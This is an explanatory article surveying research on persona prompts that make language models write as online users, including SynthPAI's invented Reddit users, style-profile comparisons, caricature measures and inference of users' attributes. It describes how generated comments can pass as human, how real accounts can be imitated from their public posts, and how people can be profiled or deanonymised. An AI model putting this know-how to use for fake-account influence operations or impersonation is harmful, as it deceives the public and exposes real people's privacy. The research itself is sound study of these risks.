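# Using persona prompts to make language models imitate online users, and the risks

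## What a persona prompt is and what it is meant to imitate

A persona prompt is text given to a language model that contains a description of a person and instructions to write as that person. Language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The description may cover age, income, job, opinions or writing habits, and the model may produce a survey answer, a line of dialogue or a social-media comment. Social scientists use persona prompts to simulate members of the public. The same technique can help one operator run many fake accounts that appear to belong to unconnected people.

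Suppose someone posts in a town's online forum that the council wants to charge £4 a day for parking at the station. A chat model with no persona might reply, "Parking charges can fund local services, but they may also burden commuters with few alternatives." A demographic persona describes a person by group attributes such as age, sex, income, education and place. Given the persona of a 58-year-old school caretaker on a low income, the model might reply, "As a school caretaker on a modest income, I find this frustrating." If the prompt also includes style rules (lower case, under 15 words, dry, no mention of the job), it might reply, "80 quid a month to leave my car in a puddle. lovely". These replies are invented, but they follow tendencies that researchers have measured.

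Real persona prompts are often simple. *Whose Personae?* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 63 studies and found prompts as short as "You are a conservative person" and "Your race is Black". Some studies instead used rows of survey data or records of real conversations. Gender was specified in 25 of the studies, age in 19 and economic status in only 5. Design researchers also use "persona prompt" to mean a request for a model to invent a profile of a typical customer. *Using AI for User Representation* (Salminen, Amin and Jansen, 2025) collected 83 of these prompts, with a median length of 66 words. The resulting profile can then be used in a persona prompt of the first kind, which asks the model to write as that person.

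### Why a description changes the output

Developers first train a base model, which only learns to continue documents such as novels, news articles and forum threads. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting the rest of a forum discussion requires simulating its participants, including their goals and writing styles. A persona prompt makes use of this by adding facts to the context, the text that the model is continuing, to change which continuations are likely.

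Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, express the idea as a mixture over possible speakers:

p(u | c) = ∫ p(u | c, z) p(z | c) dz

Here u is the next utterance, c is the context, and z is the speaker's unseen state, such as beliefs, mood and aims. The formula averages what each possible speaker would write, weighted by how well that speaker fits the context. For the parking post, suppose 60% of commuters would complain about the cost but only 10% of other people would. If the post alone gives "commuter" a weight of 0.2, the chance of a complaint is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.20. A prompt that mentions a daily train journey might raise that weight to 0.9, which would raise the chance of a complaint to 0.55.

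A short description still fits many of the speakers a model could imitate. For example, many 58-year-old caretakers have low incomes, and their views on parking differ. Kang and colleagues note that if a model invents further traits for such a persona, two separate runs will probably contradict each other. They do not count this as an error, because each run represents a different subset of the people who fit the description. Keeping the character consistent requires adding the new traits to the context or starting from a long life story.

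There is some evidence that attributes do little to specify an individual. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, gave models the age, gender, nationality, education and similar details of people who had taken part in psychology experiments. These details barely changed how well the models predicted each person's responses. The effect ranged from −0.02 to 0.02 standard deviations, and researchers usually call an effect of 0.2 small. The responses were to laboratory tasks, so the result is only indirect evidence about online comments.

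### The pull of the assistant's voice

Few people use a base model. Before releasing a chat product, developers train the model further to follow instructions and behave as a helpful assistant, which makes it an instruction-tuned model. Marks and colleagues describe this training as refining one character, the Assistant, out of the many that the base model can simulate. A persona prompt is an instruction to simulate a different character.

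*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of three open-weight models, whose parameters are public so that anyone can run and alter them, when prompted to play 275 roles. The patterns of activity differed mainly in how closely the role resembled the default Assistant, which sat almost at one end of the range. When assigned roles close to the Assistant, such as lawyer, the models typically took on the job while still identifying themselves as an AI. The study also found that training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character. A persona prompt can therefore move the output far from the assistant's voice, but the output can also slip back. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025), a study of models that play the user in a conversation, reports that assistant models reverted to their usual role in 20–60% of conversations.

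Even a model that stays in character tends to keep the assistant's manner. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) describes that manner with words such as polite, structured, complete, fluent and generic. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reports that in simulated customer-service conversations, 29.0% of human customers' turns were short, compared with 1.0% when OpenAI's GPT-4o played the customer.

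Language models also differ from people in their grammar. *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) gave models roughly 500 words of a human text, asked for 500 more in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the output with what the human had written next. GPT-4o used present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility, he dances around the ring") at 5.3 times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs and adjectives, such as "development", at 2.1 times the human rate. Base versions of Meta's Llama 3 stayed much closer to human rates than the instruction-tuned versions did, which suggests that instruction tuning is the cause. The paper could make this comparison only for Llama, because OpenAI has not given researchers an untuned GPT-4o.

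GPT-4o and Llama 3 are old models, but the problem has also appeared in newer ones. Binz and colleagues found that, in psychology experiments, the loss of human-likeness from instruction tuning grew across Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5, which is still a small effect. Kang and colleagues found that base models sometimes go off topic and can lose track of a speaker's intentions in a long conversation. Base models are also harder to direct by plain instruction.

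### Whom the model imitates, and from what material

A persona prompt may describe an invented person, in which case the comments need only be believable and consistent. It may instead describe a type of person, such as low-income men over fifty, and the comments should then be compared with what real members of that group write. Or it may be meant to imitate the holder of a real account, called the target user, and the comments can then be checked by whether that user wrote something similar. *From Persona to Personalization* (2024), a survey of role-playing systems, makes a related distinction between demographic personas, established characters and individualized personas built from one person's data. It also observes that role-play of demographic groups draws on statistical stereotypes in the model, so the result may be convincing but still a caricature of the group.

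A persona prompt can contain attributes, style rules or a user history, meaning the target user's earlier posts and replies, given to the model as examples. Attributes and style rules describe the person directly, whereas the model has to infer what the person is like from a user history. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (Schwager, Münker and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches. In one condition, the model received a biography that another model had inferred from the user's comments. In another, it received up to 29 of the user's past replies, each with the post that had prompted it, and no description. Researchers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples such as users' comments.

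### Four standards of success

Studies of persona prompts often describe an imitation as "realistic" or "faithful", which can mean at least four different things. The text may pass as human, show the attributes stated in the prompt, match a particular person's writing style, or match what that person would say.

Suppose the caretaker is a real account holder who replied to the parking post with "about time. half of them live 5 mins away". Three imitations of him would fare very differently.

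| Imitation | Passes as human | Shows the stated attributes | Matches his style | Says what he said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "80 quid a month to leave my car in a puddle. lovely" | Yes | Hardly | Yes | No |
| "As a school caretaker on a modest income, I find this frustrating." | Doubtful | Yes | No | No |
| "I support the charge. Many of these drivers live within walking distance." | Doubtful | No | No | Yes |

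The puddle comment would probably fool his neighbours, but it expresses the opposite of his opinion. This hardly matters to someone running a fake account with an invented owner, though it ruins the result for a social scientist who wants to know how caretakers feel about parking charges.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) shows that the model reply most likely to pass as human is usually not the one that best matches what the real user said. Models wrote 20 candidate replies to each of a large set of social-media posts. One method picked the candidate that a classifier was most likely to mistake for human writing, and another picked the candidate closest in meaning to the real user's reply. The two methods chose the same candidate only about 5–10% of the time, and chance alone would give 5%.

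Whether a comment passes as human also depends on the judge. It may well fool readers but still be flagged by a detector, a program that scores how likely a text is to be machine-written. *The Collective Turing Test* (2025) used human judges, who read real and generated Reddit conversations. Pagan and colleagues used detectors, reasoning that people routinely overlook cues that a program can find.

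Even a perfect imitation of an online user might persuade nobody, and a stilted comment might still change someone's mind if its argument is good.

### The measures, in small numbers

An embedding is a list of numbers that a program computes to represent a text, arranged so that similar texts get similar lists. Embedding distance is a number for how far apart two texts are in meaning or style, computed from those lists. The common version is cosine distance:

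d(a, b) = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

The cosine distance between two lists of numbers depends only on the angle between them when they are drawn as arrows. For the arrows (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the cosine of the angle is 0.8, so the distance is 1 − 0.8, or 0.2. The distance is 1 for arrows at right angles and reaches its maximum of 2 for opposite arrows.

In one example from Schwager and colleagues, a real user answered a complaint about a needless meeting with "Story of my life." The generated reply "That is annoying" was at a distance of 0.22 from the real reply, and "You should be grateful you have a job" was at 0.58. That ordering makes sense, but single scores can mislead. In another example, the user had only turned against a brand of sweets, while the model's reply insulted the person who posted, yet the distance was 0.27. A generated condolence message that said nearly the same thing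 as the real one scored slightly worse, at 0.29. Averages over hundreds of replies are more reliable than any single score.

The distance between two texts reflects different features depending on the program that computes the embeddings. Schwager and colleagues chose one that mainly reflects meaning. For authorship verification, which tests whether the same person wrote two texts, researchers want one that reflects style. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, calibrated such a test on Amazon reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people. Two reviews by the same author were 0.197 apart on average, and two by different authors were 0.371 apart. The best dividing line was 0.265, so the test would attribute a pair at 0.22 to one author and a pair at 0.31 to two. These distances can't be compared with those in Schwager and colleagues'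 system.

The AUC is the usual measure of how well a test separates two groups. For a detector, it is the chance that a random machine text scores higher than a random human one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. If two machine texts score 0.9 and 0.4, and two human texts score 0.6 and 0.2, the machine text scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUC is 0.75. Gupta and Ishihara's test reached an AUC of 0.96, meaning that a random same-author pair had a 96% chance of lying closer together than a random different-author pair. Most social-media comments are far shorter than 700 words, so they give a test less evidence.

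### Who uses persona prompts, and for which reader

Social scientists use persona prompts to stand in for survey respondents and to simulate online discussion. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (2026) also lists design work and producing training data as uses. Privacy researchers study attribute inference, which means guessing personal facts about authors from what they write. They can avoid exposing real authors by using invented ones, such as the made-up Reddit users in the SynthPAI dataset. Designers of writing tools want drafts that sound like their customer, and Gupta and Ishihara mention a protective use, disguising a vulnerable writer's style. Makers of detectors need realistic machine-written comments to test their tools on. Operators of fake accounts may want the same comments for an influence operation, a coordinated and usually covert effort to sway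 public opinion. Schwager and colleagues warn that such operators could imitate someone by collecting that person's public posts, without breaking into the account.

In all these uses, the persona belongs to the writer. This speaker persona, the identity the model writes as, is easy to confuse with audience targeting, which means fitting a message to known or guessed traits of its reader. *Two Tales of Persona in LLMs* (Tseng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) divides the research literature in the same way, into role-playing, where the persona belongs to the model, and personalization, where it belongs to the user. A comment against the parking charge in the caretaker's voice has a speaker persona. A comment that dwells on hospital visits because its reader is elderly uses audience targeting, and it could come from an account with no personality. One comment can do both, as in a covert study of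 persuasion on Reddit. However, an experiment on audience targeting alone gives no evidence that a false speaker persona makes a message more persuasive.

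## A full example: inventing Reddit users from age, income and writing style

In 2024, computer scientists at ETH Zurich released SynthPAI, a set of 7,823 invented Reddit comments by 300 invented people. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote both the people and the comments. Yukhymenko, Staab and colleagues (2024), in *A Synthetic Dataset for Personal Attribute Inference*, published their prompts along with the comments, so a reader can follow a persona from a list of attributes to a finished comment. GPT-4 is now an old model, so the results may not hold for current ones.

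The researchers made the dataset to study privacy. *Beyond Memorization*, an earlier paper by members of the same group, had shown that language models could infer facts such as age, income and home town from real Reddit comments. The models were nearly as accurate as people and far cheaper. The group kept those comments private for legal and ethical reasons, so other researchers had no shared data for measuring the problem or testing defences. Comments by invented users could be shared without exposing real people's private information. However, they had to contain clues about their authors, some easy and some hard, which real Reddit comments need not contain.

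### From eight attributes to a comment

The researchers first asked GPT-4 to list realistic people and gave it a few handwritten profiles as examples. Each profile had eight attributes: age, sex, income, education, occupation, place of residence, place of birth and relationship status. They checked all 300 profiles by hand for variety and consistency. The people are all adults, and their occupations include cryptographer, taxi driver and retired fisherman.

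A second prompt gave GPT-4 one profile at a time and asked how such a person would write on Reddit. GPT-4 replied with a short description of the person's punctuation, slang and tone, which became a permanent part of that user's persona prompt. The description is only GPT-4's guess at how, say, a retired bus driver writes, and nobody compared it with the writing of real ones.

GPT-4 wrote the opening post of each discussion in the character of one user, using real posts from a suitable forum as input. The post steered the conversation towards one attribute. For example, a thread about being single by choice gave users a reason to hint at their relationship status. The program then showed the post to the other users and asked each whether it would interest someone with that profile. Participants came from those who answered yes, and the average thread had 34 of them.

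The participants took turns over two rounds. On each turn in the first round, a user had a 70% chance of replying, and the chance fell in the second. To choose which comment the user would answer, the program scored the comments in the thread. In slightly simplified notation, the score is:

score = (5m + k + 2r) / n

Here m is the number of comments this user has already written in that branch of the discussion, and k is the number others have written there. The value of r is 1 for the opening post and 0 for everything else, and n is the length of the chain of replies leading to the comment.

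Suppose a user has written one comment in a branch that also contains two by other people, and the latest comment there ends a chain of four. That latest comment scores (5 + 2) / 4, or 1.75. A comment in another branch, with three comments by strangers and a chain of two, scores 3 / 2, or 1.5. The user is slightly more likely to return to the first conversation, even though it is deeper in the thread. If the user had never written there, the first comment would have scored 2 / 4, or 0.5. The program picked at random among the top-scoring comments, favouring higher scores. The formula is based on the researchers' intuition that people first answer the opening post, then return to conversations they have joined, and lose interest as the chain grows.

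Chat models tend to agree with whatever they have just read. To counter this, the program told users, with 70% probability, to be critical and disagree with others. The prompt also told every user to let their profile show strongly without stating it outright, so they could not write "I live in Dublin", for example.

Before commenting, the model had to write out its reasoning. It summarised the thread, recalled what this user had already said there, and considered whether it had anything new to add or any reason to disagree. It then checked its planned comment against the style description and word limit, and looked for phrases copied from other users. Only the final comment went into the thread.

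The instruction for all users, whatever their age, to choose simple words "like a teenager even" conflicted with the rest of the prompt. The style check also tested whether the comment read like the work of a 15-year-old. Together, these probably made professors and part-time baristas sound more alike.

In the last step, GPT-4 tagged each comment with any attributes a reader could infer from it. The researchers reviewed all the comments by hand, corrected the tags and graded each inference from 1 to 5 for difficulty. They also repaired 23 comments that contained gibberish or stray code. The finished dataset has 103 threads with an average of 76 comments each. Half of the comments are no longer than 69 characters.

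### The software engineer in Zurich

The paper's appendix includes a completed prompt for one user. The user is a single 35-year-old man who was born in Cleveland, Ohio, and has a master's degree in computer science. He works as a software engineer in Zurich and earns 250,000 Swiss francs a year, which puts him in the highest of the dataset's four income levels. He is also one of the users told to be critical.

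GPT-4 used these facts to produce a style it called "casual yet articulate". The engineer tends to use correct grammar and punctuation, mentions programming, and uses some American idioms. He may refer to his life in Zurich but does not boast. His comments are well structured and often give advice. The jargon clearly comes from his job, the idioms from Ohio, and the tact about his lifestyle from his salary.

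The description ends with a sample comment to someone nervous about getting married. The comment opens with "hey there, fellow redditor!", reassures the poster, includes the phrase "i'm riding solo here in Zurich", and ends by wishing them luck.

This comment reveals only two of the eight attributes, his relationship status and where he lives, and nothing about his income, job, degree or Ohio. It also conflicts with other parts of the prompt. It is almost entirely in lower case, although the style description calls for mostly correct writing, and it is kind and encouraging, although he is supposed to disagree with people. It is 109 words long, although the prompt limits his comments to between five and ten words. The general instructions also forbid phrases like "here in Zurich". With normal capitalization, the comment would read much like advice from a chat assistant.

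The appendix also shows the reasoning step for what appears to be a different user, who works in finance. The thread was about gender roles at work, and someone had said there were more female coaches than before. The reasoning step described the user as usually critical and included a plan to add a view from inside the industry. The model then generated the comment "finance? mostly guys still but definitely changing slowly". This is a much more believable Reddit comment, and it hints at the user's occupation without stating it. But it more or less agrees with the previous speaker, so the instruction to be critical had little effect.

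### The test with 40 readers

The researchers recruited 40 native English speakers through a crowd-working site to judge whether comments were written by a human or a machine. The comments were 500 from SynthPAI and 500 real ones from AskReddit, a large forum for open-ended questions. Each person judged 50 comments and two people judged every comment, for a total of 2,000 judgements.

| Comments | Judged machine-written | Judged human |
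|---|---|---|
| SynthPAI | 208 | 792 |
| Real | 170 | 830 |

Readers correctly judged SynthPAI comments 208 times and real comments 830 times. Overall, 1,038 of their 2,000 judgements were correct, or 51.9%, while guessing would give 50%.

Readers also judged 81% of all the comments to be human, even though the instructions said that some came from a language model. Anyone who answered "human" every time would have scored exactly 50%, so comparing the two rows is more informative. Readers judged 79.2% of the SynthPAI comments to be human, against 83.0% of the real ones, so they could only barely tell the two apart.

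GPT-4 and Meta's Llama 3 did little better on the same task, at about 53% each. Newer models are far better at recognising machine-written text, at least in documents of several hundred words, as Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*.

The participants saw each comment by itself, without the thread or the user's other comments. One synthetic comment begins "started hosting game nights instead of going out", and nothing about it seems odd. The fakery is easier to see in a whole thread. In one discussion of gender at work, at least eleven users say that some field, such as academia, law, hospitality or clean technology, "isn't immune" to bias, or use nearly the same words. Any one of these comments might fool a reader, but a real forum would be unlikely to produce so many in a row. The 51.9% therefore applies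 only to single short comments, and an account with a visible history would be harder to pass off as real.

### Can a model recover the attributes?

In the second test, the researchers gave a model all of one user's comments and asked it to reason step by step and guess the user's attributes. If the guesses are right, the text must contain some trace of the persona. Of the 18 models they tried, GPT-4 did best, with 76% of its guesses correct overall.

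In one example, the user is a 25-year-old male gym trainer in Rio de Janeiro. His comments include "block parties with samba beats are legit unexpected workouts here". GPT-4 guessed that he was a male personal trainer between 25 and 35, living in Rio. The mention of samba was an important clue to the city.

The accuracy varied by attribute. The middle column below gives the number of users, out of 300, for whom the researchers kept a label.

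| Attribute | Users with a verified label | GPT-4's accuracy on those labels |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 141 | 92.8% |
| Place of birth | 36 | 88.0% |
| Place of residence | 127 | 80.0% |
| Relationship status | 129 | 79.2% |
| Occupation | 232 | 73.9% |
| Education | 139 | 73.0% |
| Age | 148 | 69.4% |
| Income | 158 | 66.7% |

Sex had two possible answers in this dataset and income had four, so a random guess would be right half the time for sex and a quarter of the time for income. Higher accuracy for sex therefore doesn't by itself show that GPT-4 plays a man or a woman more faithfully than it plays a rich or a poor person.

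The middle column matters more. With 300 users and eight attributes, the comments could have revealed 2,400 facts. The researchers kept 1,110 of them (46%), using a label only if a person had verified that the comments allowed the inference and the inferred value matched the profile. Before this last filter, the human labels matched the profiles 83% of the time. The filter therefore removed cases in which the comments suggested the wrong kind of person before GPT-4 was scored. For sex, GPT-4 was right about 92.8% of 141 users, or about 131 people. For the other 159 users, the comments gave either no usable clue or a misleading one.

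The missing labels shouldn't all be counted as failures, though, because the agents were told not to state their attributes outright, and most conversations give nobody a reason to mention where they were born. Real people also leave most of these facts out of most comments. GPT-4 may have followed its personas much better than 46% suggests or somewhat worse than 76% suggests, and there is no way to tell which from this test.

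*Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a later study, avoids the problem by using all 300 SynthPAI authors. It predicted their ages from part of the internal state of one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The predictions were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the typical age. They fell within five years of the true age for 47.7% of the authors, compared with 24.0% for the simple guess. So the stated age affected the comments across the whole dataset, but not enough to predict most authors' ages to within five years.

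### Why neither test shows resemblance to a real person

All of this evidence concerns invented people, so there are no comments from a real engineer in Zurich to compare with the generated ones. Readers judged only whether a comment seemed human, so a comment could pass while sounding nothing like a highly paid software engineer. The attribute test measured only whether a model could infer the profile from the text, which is easy when the text is a caricature. If every invented Brazilian mentioned samba, the model would identify place of residence more accurately, even though the comments would be a worse imitation of how Brazilians write.

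There is also a circularity in the GPT-4 results, because GPT-4 both wrote the comments and guessed who had written them. If it wrongly associated slang with low income, it would add slang when playing a low earner and then read the slang as a sign of low income. *SocialMaze* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests of social reasoning, includes a task that asks models to recover age and gender from product reviews that other models wrote in character. The paper describes this task as a measure of whether the two sets of models share stereotypes, rather than of inference about real populations. Using a different model as the guesser doesn't remove the problem, since models trained on similar text probably have similar stereotypes.

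Yukhymenko and colleagues compared GPT-4's accuracy on SynthPAI with its accuracy on the real Reddit users in the earlier paper. For each attribute, the two were within 12.3 percentage points of each other, and the ranking of the models was the same. After a commercial tool had removed names, places and similar details from the SynthPAI comments, GPT-4 still got the place of residence right about half the time, which also fits the earlier findings. These results are good evidence that SynthPAI can replace private data in tests of inference tools, as its makers intended, but they do not show that the invented users write like the groups they belong to. Testing that would require comparing their comments with those of real people who share their attributes.

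### From a real account to a persona

Inferring attributes from a real person's posts can also supply a persona, with the same sort of profile that GPT-4 invented for SynthPAI. Schwager and colleagues used inferred biographies of this kind as personas in their experiment.

The inference is fairly accurate on real accounts. *GraphProfiler* (Khan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 208 Reddit users who displayed their age and sex beside their usernames. The researchers first removed comments in which users stated these facts directly. The plain method from *Beyond Memorization*, now with GPT-4o, got 92.1% of the labels right, though it failed on seven users whose histories were too long for the model. On 700 selected SynthPAI labels, it scored 88.7%, compared with 76% for GPT-4 in 2024, but the set of labels and the marking rules were different.

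Khan and colleagues also traced each of their method's inferences to the posts it was based on. The posts cited for a user's age or sex were typically about 3% of that user's history. Given only those posts, a model recovered the attribute 51.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for an equal number of random posts. A few revealing comments can therefore supply much of a demographic persona.

A model with web access may not need anyone to collect a user's posts. In *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) gave models only usernames from X, formerly Twitter, and asked them to infer each user's age group, gender, social class and politics. The main test covered 1,384 people who had shared their usernames and personal details in a 2018 survey. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right more than half the time on all four attributes,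 and its o3 model on all but politics. Both models were most accurate on gender.

These results are less impressive than they look because they were compared with random guessing, and the categories were very uneven. The "adult" group ran from 25 to 64, and the median age in the original survey was 33, so a program that always answered "adult" would probably have been right more than half the time. The class and politics categories also had broad middle groups.

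The study's second test used 48 dummy accounts with posts that GPT-4o had written from persona prompts. X suspended 21 of them, mostly soon after they became public. The models then had only a name and a picture for each suspended account, but their predictions of gender and politics were about as accurate as before. At least some of the predictions therefore came from the name or picture rather than anything the user had written. The dummy posts were also rather obvious, such as one in which a young, liberal, middle-class man calls himself "officially a walking Gen Z stereotype".

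Newer systems collect much more than four attributes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, built an agent that starts from a person's name and employer and searches the web, using each new fact to plan the next search. They tested it on 30 consenting computer scientists. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found about 96 facts per person, and human checkers confirmed 93% of them. Human experts found about 15 facts per person in 18 minutes. Academics leave an unusually tidy public record, and the researchers chose them as a worst case, so most people would be harder to profile.

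A pseudonym offers less protection than it used to. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) matched pseudonymous accounts to each other or to named people by comparing what they had written. At its best, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. Someone building a persona could therefore combine what a person has said under several names, including things the person wanted to keep separate.

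Models may have learned enough from their training data to recognize some very active users. Desai and colleagues showed models single Reddit comments from after the models' training data ended and asked who had written them, with no web access and no list of candidates. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 named the right account for 31% of the comments. For users with more than 500 posts and comments in the same forum over the past year, it was right 69% of the time. They attribute this to how much of a person's writing was probably in the training data. Deleting old posts does not remove what an existing model has learned from them.

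The researchers then asked another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, to imitate 565 accounts by writing two comments for each. It received a username and the name of a forum, but no attributes, style description or user history. When the researchers later showed Opus 5.5 these comments and asked who had written them, it named the intended user from at least one comment for 88 accounts (16%). Most of these were accounts that the model already knew well. It named 74 (45%) of the 166 accounts that it had both rated as familiar and recognised from real comments, and none of the 149 that were neither familiar nor recognised.

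Unlike the engineer in Zurich, these 565 users are real. But Opus 5.5 again both wrote the imitations and judged them, so a match may mean only that it associates certain subjects or phrases with a username. The researchers did not test whether the imitations would fool people who know these users from the forum.

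## Experiments on groups: does the model write like the people described?

Unlike the invented engineer in Zurich, the groups that personas describe have real members. Malik, Jiang and Chai (2024), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Writing Styles of Persona-Assigned LLMs*, collected Reddit comments from 35 groups and compared them with comments written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5, Mistral's Mixtral and Meta's Llama 3. These models are now old, so their scores are mainly of historical interest, but later studies face the same measurement problems.

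### Style profiles of 35 groups

The personas covered four generations, 14 places, ten professions and seven political positions. The researchers used forums to represent these groups, such as r/AskNYC for New Yorkers and r/teenagers for Generation Z, and took 35,000 real comments from them. They gave the models the posts those comments replied to, told them to take a role, such as a person from New York City, and asked for ten comments on each post.

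To compute a style profile, the researchers ran every comment through LISA, a program that scores a text on 768 statements such as "the author uses offensive language". They kept the 20 highest-scoring statements for each comment. A statistical method had already grouped the statements into eight broad styles, based on which ones tended to occur together in 140,727 other Reddit comments. A group's profile is the share of each style in all its comments combined. The "simple" style dominated every profile, so the researchers dropped it and rescaled the other seven.

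These are the profiles for conservatives. Two styles, cheerful and unenthusiastic, had a share of zero throughout.

| Style | Reddit | Llama 3 | Mixtral | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judgmental | 45% | 46% | 46% | 34% |
| Direct | 24% | 34% | 0% | 2% |
| Analytical | 18% | 6% | 6% | 23% |
| Professional | 7% | 14% | 48% | 41% |
| Inquiry | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Divergence from Reddit | – | 1.12 | 6.31 | 1.59 |

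The last row is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of shares is from another:

D = Σ P(i) log(P(i) / Q(i))

P(i) is the share of style i among the real commenters and Q(i) is its share in the model's comments. Identical profiles give 0.

The divergence scores can mislead. The formula doesn't work when a model's share of a style is zero, so the researchers replaced zeros with a tiny number, which sharply raises the score when a model misses a style that real users have. Llama 3's conservatives asked no questions, while questions made up 5% of the real conservatives' profile, and that gap accounts for about 1.07 of Llama 3's score of 1.12. Without questions, Llama 3 would score about 0.05 and GPT-3.5 about 0.52, a much wider gap than the table shows. Llama 3 scored far better on centrists, at 0.27, even though the direct style made up 6% of its centrists'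 profile and 27% of the real centrists'. The real centrists asked no questions either, so leaving questions out did not raise that score.

Llama 3's profiles were usually the closest to Reddit's, and came very close for Generation Z, with a divergence of 0.09. GPT-3.5 made its Parisians far too cheerful (68%, against 24% on Reddit). Mixtral sounded formal in every persona. Its share of the professional style ranged from 26% to 61% across the seven political personas, compared with 5% to 11% for the real groups. Because this fault appears for both anarchists and conservatives, it probably comes from the assistant's manner added by instruction tuning rather than from a stereotype of either group.

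Forums are a rough substitute for groups. Many members of Generation Z are no longer teenagers, and people may write differently in a forum for lawyers than lawyers do elsewhere. Malik and colleagues also compared persona text with text written without a persona, and found that the text for chefs, socialists and Generation Z differed most. This comparison measures how much the persona changed the writing, but not whether the change brought it closer to the group's.

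### How little the attributes predict

Even a perfect model could learn only a limited amount from a demographic persona, because people who share a few attributes still differ widely. *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations* (Hu and Collier, 2024) estimated that limit using ten datasets in which people had rated texts, mostly social-media posts, for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony. The raters' recorded attributes explained between 0.5% and 10.6% of the variation in their ratings. For comparison, attributes explained 71.9% of the variation in how Americans voted for president in 2012, though the attributes in that survey included political attitudes as well as demographics.

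As these figures suggest, adding the attributes to a prompt helped little. In the irony dataset, attributes explained 9% of the variation in ratings, and including them improved the models' predictions by one percentage point on average. Including attributes made GPT-4's predictions of toxicity ratings slightly worse. But on survey questions that depend heavily on who is answering, the best large model captured 81% of what a statistical model fitted to the real answers could explain. Models can use attributes when the attributes matter, but attributes usually have little effect on how people react to a typical post.

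This result concerns ratings, and writing style might depend more on who someone is. Still, it is a reason to distrust vivid personas. If age, sex and income predict little of how a person reacts to a parking charge, a persona whose every comment reflects those traits is an exaggeration.

A persona may barely affect how a model judges a post, even if it dominates the comments the model writes. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (Yang, Hechtbauer and colleagues, 2026) tested three models by having them rate content such as possible hate speech in the roles of different demographic groups. The personas' ratings largely agreed with one another and did not match those of the real groups.

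### Measuring caricature

In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) tried to measure caricature, which they define as text that exaggerates what sets a group apart, at the expense of the topic. They gave GPT-4 a one-line prompt saying that a certain person had posted a comment on a certain topic to an online forum. The 15 personas varied in race or ethnicity, gender, politics and age, and one was just "a person". Each of the 30 topics had a general and a specific version, such as cars and overcoming a fear of driving. They generated 100 comments for every combination.

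They first checked whether a classifier could tell a persona's comments from those of the plain "person". It could do so better than chance for every persona, though men and women were the hardest to distinguish. Difference alone is no fault, since real groups do hold different views. The second step therefore placed the comments on a scale between words typical of the persona and words typical of the topic:

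exaggeration = (s − t) / (p − t)

Here s is the position of the persona's comments on the topic, t is the position of a plain person's comments on it, and p is the position of the persona's comments when the prompt names no topic. If t is 0.1, p is 0.5 and s is 0.2, the score is 0.25. A score of 0 means the persona's comments on the topic have the same position as a plain person's, and a score of 1 means they have the same position as the persona's comments when no topic is named.

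The nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas scored highest for exaggeration. On the topic of computers and electronics, for example, GPT-4 wrote about identity when playing a nonbinary person and about computers when playing simply "a person". General, uncontroversial topics such as health produced the most exaggeration, and the scores fell steadily as the researchers made the health topic more specific.

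The study compares GPT-4's writing only with other GPT-4 writing. If real nonbinary people brought up their identity as often as the persona did, the score would be the same, so a high score suggests caricature but does not prove it. The score can also miss stereotypes. The woman persona scored low, yet when the prompt named no topic, one of its comments began "I recently purchased a new vacuum cleaner". The other personas did not write about housework.

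*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (2024) reports a series of studies with 3,200 human participants, four models and 16 demographic identities. The models misrepresented the groups and flattened them, making their members seem more alike than they are. According to the paper, both faults come from how developers train models, and newer models are likely to share them if the training stays the same.

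### What a label calls up

A common explanation is that people rarely name their group when they write, so the training text does little to connect a group's label with its members' writing. A caretaker complaining about parking, for example, doesn't begin with "as a caretaker". The word "caretaker" appears mostly in text about caretakers, often written by outsiders. A persona prompt that uses the label would then make the model draw on descriptions of the group instead of the group's own writing.

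Several findings fit this account. *PersonaFactory* (Doan, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), which built a bank of synthetic personas, found that models asked for Swiss people mostly produced watchmakers and software engineers. Writing about Switzerland often mentions watches, but few Swiss people make them. The account also predicts that "man" and "woman" should cause less exaggeration than rarer labels, because those words appear in every kind of text, and Cheng and colleagues found that they do.

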